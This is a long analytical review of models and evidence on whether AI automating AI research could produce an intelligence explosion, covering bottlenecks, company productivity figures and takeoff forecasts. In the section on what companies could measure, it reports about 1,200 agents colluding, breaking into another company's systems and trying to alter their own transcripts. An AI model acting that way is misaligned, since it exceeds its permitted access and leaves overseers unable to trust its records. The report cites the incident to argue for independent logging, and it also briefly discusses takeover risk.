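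Better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier experiments a company can run, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. Learning from smaller experiments is a more promising way around the compute limit. If an experiment at a thousandth of the full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. But this would be a one-time gain, so to sustain an acceleration, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller experiments.

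Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible, since scaling laws already predict large models' errors from those of small ones. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a small test would have understated its value. Researchers most need to know how often the ranking of two algorithms changes between small and large runs.

Even if labour and computing power are complements, the ceiling on research effort may be high. In the table, unlimited labour can only double research effort if σ is 0.5, but can increase it 512-fold if σ is 0.9. Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but a large temporary speed-up is still possible unless σ is well below 1.

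### The slowest task

Some research tasks may resist automation for much longer than others. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law, the general formula behind Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.65 times faster. Even if AI did that 40% instantly, the project would go only 1.67 times faster.

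The formula assumes that the other 60% never shrinks, but in AI research, new models keep taking over more tasks, and the people who did them can move to the remaining ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones therefore makes the speed-up depend on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

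Tadepalli applies a similar model to AI research itself. In it, people can do every task, and AI can do a share that grows as it improves. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most about 370 times what the human staff could produce alone. With a σ of zero, the limit would be 10 times, as under Amdahl's law.

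For an explosion, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the AI labour that the chips supply, which depends on efficiency. Each doubling must also more than double the limit set by the tasks that only people can do, which depends on capability.

Gains in efficiency and gains in capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more and more AI labour for the automated tasks but still has to wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. For example, a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more can never have the equivalent of more than 10,000 researchers, even if AI learns to do every task.

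Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency returns means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling. His estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, so each doubling of research effort would raise the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability was too slow in 7%, and both were too slow in 7%.

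To get the capability figure, Tadepalli assumed that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Using the distribution of task lengths in METR's test, he found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After three doublings, 6% of the work would be left. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to computing power.

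The capability estimate is not very sensitive to how strongly tasks bottleneck one another. If σ were zero instead of 0.61, capability returns would fall to about 1.35, still enough for an explosion. The assumption about task length is a more serious weakness. GPT-5's mixed record on tasks of equal length suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. If the last tasks left to automate are hard because they need judgement, AI may not automate them at the estimated rate even as its time horizon grows.

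Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely than the simulations suggest. But the model could also understate the likelihood, because it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on that task. The model also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks.

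### When chips and money join the loop

The assumption of a fixed stock of chips applies only to the first months or years of automated research. AI can also help design better chips, and revenue from AI can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive.

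If each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency 0.8 times and chip performance 0.3 times, neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.1 times, which is enough. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by the same four economists, gives the condition in terms of money, with the economy having to get back more than a dollar of output for every dollar it spends on running AI.

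In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change the result as long as the automated share grew fast enough. This condition resembles Tadepalli's condition on capability, and it lacks the same kind of evidence. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow the rest.

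The six-year date is less certain than the condition for explosive growth. Better software can be used almost immediately, but better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. If each generation of chips takes some minimum time, Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth through the hardware loop. Better chips could still relieve a shortage of experiments, but over years instead of weeks.

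### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with enough chips, a company may be unable to use all its AI researchers. The standard equation allows for some duplicated effort through λ. If λ is 0.5, making research 100 times faster takes 10,000 times as many researchers. But the equation implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

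AI research has similar sequences, because some calculations in any training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a single run beyond some point takes faster chips or other technical advances. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and argues that it limits how many researchers can contribute at any given time.

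Whether an explosion happens then depends on how fast this limit rises. Suppose r is 1.5 and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software quality doubles.

- If the limit also doubles each time, it makes no difference to the acceleration.
- If the limit doubles only 0.8 times, the effective r is 1.2. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If the limit doubles only two-thirds of a time, the effective r is 1, and growth is merely exponential.

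AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones in some ways. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

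Trammell argues that past estimates of r can't show how fast the limit rises, because research teams have rarely grown fast enough to reach it. He doesn't claim that coordination will prevent or even delay an explosion. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size can change.

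### Three-month training runs

Training runs of three months or more would slow the loop even if ideas were plentiful. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months, and from the third doubling onwards each doubling takes less than three months. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, the nine doublings in those 17 months would instead take about 29 months. Progress would then settle at four doublings a year, only one and a half times today's pace.

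A single training run could improve software by several doublings if researchers had collected enough improvements during the previous run. But for progress to go ten times as fast as today, each run would have to improve software about a hundredfold with four runs a year, or about fivefold with monthly runs.

Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's 2025 report on the software intelligence explosion, conclude that workarounds could allow a runaway loop despite slow training and compute-intensive experiments. Chan and colleagues describe two workarounds for slow training. Developers can keep training an existing model instead of starting again, and they can use gains in training efficiency to reach a given ability sooner.

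A company has to divide any efficiency gain between shorter training runs and better models. For example, if training became 16 times more efficient, the company could cut a three-month run to about three weeks and still train with four times as much effective computing power. Later gains could shorten runs further, but some calculations have to be done in sequence, which sets a minimum length. Some improvements, such as code that lets an existing model run on fewer chips, need no new training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these workarounds can go, and there is no direct evidence on how much training time would slow the loop.

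So retraining probably slows the loop, perhaps by a lot at first. But even if every improvement needed a new training run of some minimum length, Ord's theorem would rule out only a finite-time singularity, and growth could still be very fast.

### Data from the slower parts of the world

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that outperform them at a task.

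In mathematics and coding, developers partly avoid the shortage of human text by training models on their own automatically checked attempts. Much of AI research suits this method too. For example, an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. The shortage is therefore more likely to limit what the resulting systems can do elsewhere than to stop the loop inside AI research.

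Biology is harder because the feedback comes from the physical world. One computer can run about 10,000 one-minute software tests in a week, while a week-long experiment on cells gives one result, which may be noisy. More laboratories would produce more data, but they cost money and take time to build.

An explosion could therefore be lopsided, with AI systems far beyond people at programming but much less advanced in medicine. Chalmers allowed for this when he separated the ability that amplifies itself from the abilities people care about. Systems that reason better might learn more from each experiment, but it is still unclear how far skills learned from automatic checks carry over to other fields.

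### What could stop an explosion and what could only delay it

Several mild obstacles could together stop an explosion that none of them would stop alone. Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r is 1.89, for language models. If σ is 1, labour accounts for 70% of research effort, and the limit on useful researchers doubles only 0.8 times for each doubling of software quality, the effective r is 1.89 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 1.06. The same adjustments would reduce the estimate for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.71, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

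Any one of three obstacles could stop a software intelligence explosion. Large experiments could prove nearly irreplaceable, the set of tasks that only people can do could shrink too slowly, or coordination could fail to keep up with the number of AI researchers. Long training runs are more likely to delay an explosion than to stop it, because developers can shorten the runs or put more improvements into each one. Scarce data would mainly delay progress in fields where results are slow to check.

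The shortage of experiments may also delay an explosion rather than block it, once the stock of chips can grow. AI companies could then buy more chips and run more experiments, but only as fast as factories and power plants can be built. More chips would help much less with a task that no AI system can perform, or with a large group of AI researchers that can't divide up its work.

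## Is AI already accelerating AI research, and how soon would an explosion show?

AI companies should be the first to notice whether scarce chips, hard-to-automate tasks or slow training hold back automated research, because AI systems already do much of the companies' work. The figures they published in 2026 measure how much work the AI systems do (activity), how much more the staff get done as a result (output), or how fast the models improve (pace). Activity can rise with little gain in output, for example when agents write a lot of code that nobody needs. Even when output does rise, the pace may not if good ideas get harder to find as quickly as researchers get better at finding them.

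### How much of the work AI systems do

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts all code equally, whether it corrects an error message or changes how a model learns.

A later Anthropic report, which Chan and colleagues cite, measures research more directly. Between March and August 2026, the proportion of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. But if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, because AI completes some work that nobody would otherwise have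 done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of software errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. An agent can run all day on an experiment that fails, or finish in an hour what would take a person a week, so 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to 3.1 extra researchers.

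OpenAI's other figures show that people still do part of the work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### How much more the staff get done

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A commenter on a post about this figure by METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that if engineers used to spend half their time coding, and projects still need code and other work in the same proportions, engineers could at most double the amount of code they write, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers now write much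 more code for each hour of other work, and some of the extra code is presumably worth less.

Staff surveys give another estimate. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in a staff survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

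By the autumn, staff who used Anthropic's most capable unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

Testing models on a fixed task avoids relying on self-assessment. Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is strong evidence that Claude is better than people at optimising a program whose speed it can measure, but it is little evidence about the speed of research as a whole, because someone also has to decide what is worth optimising.

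The number of experiments is a broader measure of output. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, which could explain part of the rise.

### Whether the models improve faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best evidence on the pace of AI progress. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so compute growth does not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

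The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. It covers progress on well-specified tasks, and METR's staff disagreed about some of the conclusions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimated size of an acceleration also depends on its assumed starting point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes two estimates that Anthropic made in the spring from the same scores. Growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4, if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

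The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. But METR also had scores for newer, unreleased models, which continued the faster trend. A one-off jump therefore looks less likely than it did in the spring.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

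Staff feel 12 times as productive, but progress is only about 1.9 times as fast. Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap. The 12-fold figure also describes the newest model, while the 1.9-fold figure is an average over the year. But a large gap would be normal even with perfect measurements, because faster staff still have to wait for chips and training runs.

Estimates of that gap differ. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough to double progress. If the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of staff productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of 0.19 and Redwood's implies 0.43. METR's two figures, taken at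 face value, imply about 0.26.

### Tests without a ready-made question

AI agents do best at research when people give them a problem and a way to score the answer. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of agents to find better ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

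Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results. This avoids two weaknesses of other tests, since narrow tasks leave out the open-ended part of research and anonymous peer review is erratic. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers outright.

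Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them stricter. But agents that choose their own questions seem to have similar trouble. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, where standards are lower, but not good enough for a conference's main programme, and gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions, so the ratings may be too high or too low.

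AI's research judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The rise between the two models is more informative than the 64% itself. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human choice was poor, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

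Anthropic argues that AI's weak judgement need not hold progress back for long. Breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work. This is a good argument for a large speed-up but a weaker one for an explosion. If choosing directions took up a twentieth of the work and people still had to do all the choosing, research could go at most 20 times as fast. Going faster than that would require AI to do some of the choosing too.

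### How strong the loop has to be

Even a clear doubling of pace would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power also grew during that year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating if all outside inputs stopped growing. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, and each extra point would have to raise research productivity enough to bring the next one sooner, even though ideas get harder to find.

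They assume that better algorithms triple training efficiency every year and arrive at a threshold of 15% more research productivity per index point. Anthropic would meet it, for example, if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Progress over the previous two years seems to have fallen short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that even if AI had made research four times as productive, which they consider very likely an overestimate, the gain would have been 9% per point over about 16 points. At the threshold rate, productivity would have risen more than ninefold over the same span.

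The gains in the newer staff reports may come closer to the threshold. The reported productivity gain doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model. If those models were at most five index points apart, productivity would have grown by at least about 15% per point, which would meet the threshold. Anthropic gains nearly 30 points a year, so five points takes about two months. If the models were three months apart, the gain would be about 10% per point.

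If people exaggerate by the same factor in both reports, the exaggeration cancels out of this comparison. The more serious problem is that a company's research does not necessarily become twice as productive when its employees do their own jobs twice as fast. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains had not reached the threshold by September, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

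The threshold is also uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call their numbers "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They think the most uncertain part of the loop is how strongly better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. An acceleration could still fade if data, chips or experiments ran short, but they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming.

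Anthropic's safety policy has a different threshold, for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. That threshold concerns the speed of progress, and a company could cross it while still depending entirely on new chips and staff to speed up further.

### How many improvements it takes to detect acceleration

Research progress is partly luck, so a run of quick improvements can occur even when the underlying rate is steady. Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take to distinguish such a run from real acceleration under very favourable conditions. In their model, improvements, which they call ideas, arrive at random times, and each one multiplies software quality by the same factor. An observer sees every idea as it arrives, and knows both the starting rate and how much each idea would raise that rate if research were accelerating.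 After a fixed number of ideas, the observer has to decide whether the rate is constant or rising, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

The number of ideas needed follows what Li and colleagues call a cube-root law. If each idea raises the rate by an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many ideas, because four is the cube root of eight squared. The number rises less than eightfold because small effects accumulate. Even if no single idea makes a visible difference, the hundredth arrives much sooner than one would expect from the first.

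Those four times as many ideas, each with an eighth of the effect, produce only half as much acceleration. An explosion made of many small ideas is therefore easier to detect early than one made of a few large ones. The table uses Chan and colleagues' central estimates, with software quality initially doubling about every 4.5 months. "Time left" is the time until the equation reaches infinity.

| Each idea improves software | Ideas needed | Months until the decision | Months left, on average | 90% range of months left | Share of the expected wait left |
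|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 | 60% |
| by 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 | 33% |
| twofold | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 | 9% |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 | 1% |

If progress comes in doublings, software will already be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start by the time the test produces a result. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because researchers haven't measured anything that corresponds to the size of an idea in the model.

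The delay matters because responding takes time. Suppose a government needs 12 months to put new rules in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity in this model. With doubling-sized ideas, it has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. Starting at 4.5 months would be too late. This result depends on the model's assumption that every idea speeds up research immediately. If ideas took a fixed time to deploy, the model would have no singularity, although growth could still become extremely fast.

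A real observer would need more data than the table suggests. If the starting rate were unknown, the number of ideas needed would probably rise by about 60%, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the observer did not know how small the acceleration might be, no fixed number of ideas would guarantee a reliable answer. Testing after every idea would produce more false alarms than testing once. The test also assumes that acceleration starts with the first observation.

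Ideas are hard to count. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. An observer could count 722, 719 or 372 ideas. A pause in training could also look like a shortage of ideas in the data. OpenAI, for example, paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer to improve security.

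Analysts have had trouble dating even the change of pace in 2024. It appears in April on Epoch AI's index, but in October on METR's time horizon, where it is less than half as large.

### Why the date would stay uncertain

Researchers could detect an acceleration and still not know when it would reach a given level. In the model of Li and colleagues, if each idea produces a doubling and every other number is known exactly, chance alone leaves a 90% range of 10 to 32 months from the start to the singularity.

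Uncertainty about r, the returns to research effort, adds a long tail of later dates. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a range for r that matches Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision. That range gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1, the condition for a singularity. If it does, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The chance of a longer wait only halves each time the wait doubles, because progress accelerates extremely slowly when r is just above 1.

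These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why a few years without a singularity would not refute the feedback argument. The chance that none occurs within five years is about 37%, including the 26% of cases with no singularity.

A precise measurement of r over a few years could not settle whether there will be a singularity either. The condition Ord uses is that the total time needed for all further gains, continuing without end, is finite. Any finite series of gains adds only a finite amount of time, so measuring it cannot show whether the total is finite.

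Suppose the growth rate of software quality rises in proportion to that quality until software is a thousand times better, then stops rising. The data up to that point would fit a hyperbola perfectly, but there would be no singularity. Growth could also be exactly exponential for the first thousandfold gain and hyperbolic afterwards. That would lead to a singularity, but measurements during the exponential stretch would give no sign of it.

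Measuring r over the next few doublings would still be very useful. It could show whether progress is likely to become several times faster in that range, which matters for safety even if the rate of progress never becomes infinite.

### What companies could measure

The companies hold most of the data needed to answer these questions. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or do not specify what companies must report. The table lists measurements that would help and the question each could answer.

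| Measurement | Question it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to chips and not to people | Is AI replacing human research labour? |
| How researchers divide their working time | Which tasks are holding up the rest? |
| Share of research contributions that AI systems make | How close is research to full automation? |
| Research productivity with each new model | Does the gain exceed 15% per index point? |
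| Efficiency gains at fixed tasks | Can software progress sustain itself? |
| Incidents in which AI systems undermine oversight | Can people still trust and control the research? |

Spending figures are hard to interpret without a breakdown by use. A company that spends a larger share of its budget on chips might be using them to do the work of its staff or to train larger models.

Records of how researchers spend their working time would show where the bottleneck has moved. Anthropic expects that people will soon only review code rather than write it, and that review will then limit progress if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. If researchers spent most of their day reviewing code, better coding models would speed up research only a little more until AI could review the code too.

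Companies could measure productivity by randomly assigning staff to the newest model or the previous one, as METR did in its pilot with Claude Fable 5. Repeating such a trial with every release, on several kinds of research, would replace the weakest number in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. The trials would reduce productivity somewhat, because half the participants would have to use an older model for a while.

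Efficiency is probably the most valuable thing to measure. Existing estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, an intelligence explosion never happened when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of the range, but happened 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Companies could narrow this range by regularly reporting how much computing power their best current methods need to reach a fixed score. They would also have to test those methods at several scales, because some apparent efficiency gains come from growth in computing power.

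Reports of AI systems evading oversight bear on whether measurements of research speed are reliable, though they don't measure speed themselves. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated with one another, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. If agents can alter the records of their work, companies need independent logs to establish how much research the agents did and whether the results are real.

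## What do forecasts of AI takeoff predict, and on what assumptions?

Takeoff is AI's passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of it differ widely because forecasters have to fill the gaps in the companies' data with assumptions. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Forecasters now use these words in other senses, which has made some of their disagreements look larger than they are.

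### Sudden or continuous

Christiano argued for a continuous takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in an online exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano assumes that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would speed up economic growth almost as much and give its owners almost as much military power. The world would therefore already be changing very quickly when the most powerful systems arrived.

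Yudkowsky accepts the premise but rejects the inference, because a design with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but that warning had little practical use. Impact can also depend on thresholds outside the technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes up most of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expects the economy to grow at its usual pace until a superhuman AI suddenly kills everyone.

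Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show that progress in engineering will be smooth. He also takes human evolution as evidence that a small change in design can unlock a wide range of abilities.

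Yudkowsky's examples show that a jump is possible, but not that one is likely. So far, AI has developed more as Christiano expected, since systems that cannot replace the best researchers already earn billions of dollars and write most of the code at leading AI companies. This doesn't rule out a later threshold.

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Doubling output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas growth of 3% a year doubles it in about 23 years.

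A takeoff can count as slow under this test and still be very fast. Suppose the annual growth rate starts at 3% and doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%. Output more than doubles over years two through five, before any one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff counts as slow. But in six years, growth has risen from an ordinary rate to one that almost triples the economy in a year. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people hear "slow" and assume powerful AI is a long way off.

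Smooth progress in AI can also look sudden in economic statistics. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* supposes that AI can perfectly replace human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, total output grows by about 12% in the first year, 82% in the second and 438% in the third. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but hardly anyone would notice its contribution to the total before the first year.

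Christiano's recent forecasts show that a continuous takeoff offers little comfort. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he now thinks there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In his Hinton Lectures, he argues that AI will probably start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already started to automate mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

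### Davidson's two models

Davidson's 2023 model put numbers on a continuous takeoff. Its central quantity is effective compute, which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define as computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and software. The investment and research then produce more effective compute.

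The length of the takeoff depends mostly on how much more effective compute is assumed to be needed to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. If it takes 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If automation raises growth to a hundredfold a year, the takeoff lasts two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives Davidson's central forecast as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, and describes this takeoff as continuous but steep.

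Assuming that human-level AI arrived by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 20% chance that it would last more than ten years.

The date that Davidson's model gives for human-level AI now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports the model's median as 2043, while the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports it as 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and updating those figures moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The date was always uncertain, because the model used a comparison with the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need.

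Davidson's later model with Houlden, from 2025, estimates how much progress software alone could produce after AI systems have taken over AI research. The estimate depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to research effort, and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, but only about 20% that more than ten years would. The distance to the limits matters most for the ten-year forecast, and it is the hardest of the three inputs to measure.

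### Coding, then judgement, then explosion

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded, thinks that counting gains in efficiency misses the main cause of an explosion. Its December 2025 model concentrates on "research taste", the ability to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The model has three stages:

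1. AI automates coding. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading company's whole coding staff.
2. AI catches up in research taste. The second milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until it reaches superintelligence or progress slows down.

The first stage extrapolates METR's time horizon, with adjustments for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research. The group also assumed that the horizon would grow at an accelerating rate until it became infinite. Assuming ordinary exponential growth instead, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, delayed the forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth at the faster pace seen since 2024, the forecast was 2030.

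In the third stage, the outcome depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 months, which is a finite-time singularity. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the tenth takes about two and a half years.

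The group's earlier takeoff model, built for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used a ratio of about 0.7. The new model's median ratio was 1.2 when only research taste improved, and the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. In the other simulations, AI could still reach superintelligence through growth in computing power, but more slowly. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% in less than a year and 60% in less than three.

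Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. For instance, the group based its estimate of how fast research taste improves on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

### How the dates moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its models gave a median date of 2027 or 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but Lifland's own median was 2030. The table shows how his forecasts and Kokotajlo's have changed since. The later rows use a more demanding milestone, so the forecasts have moved earlier by more than the dates suggest.

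| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | 2030 |
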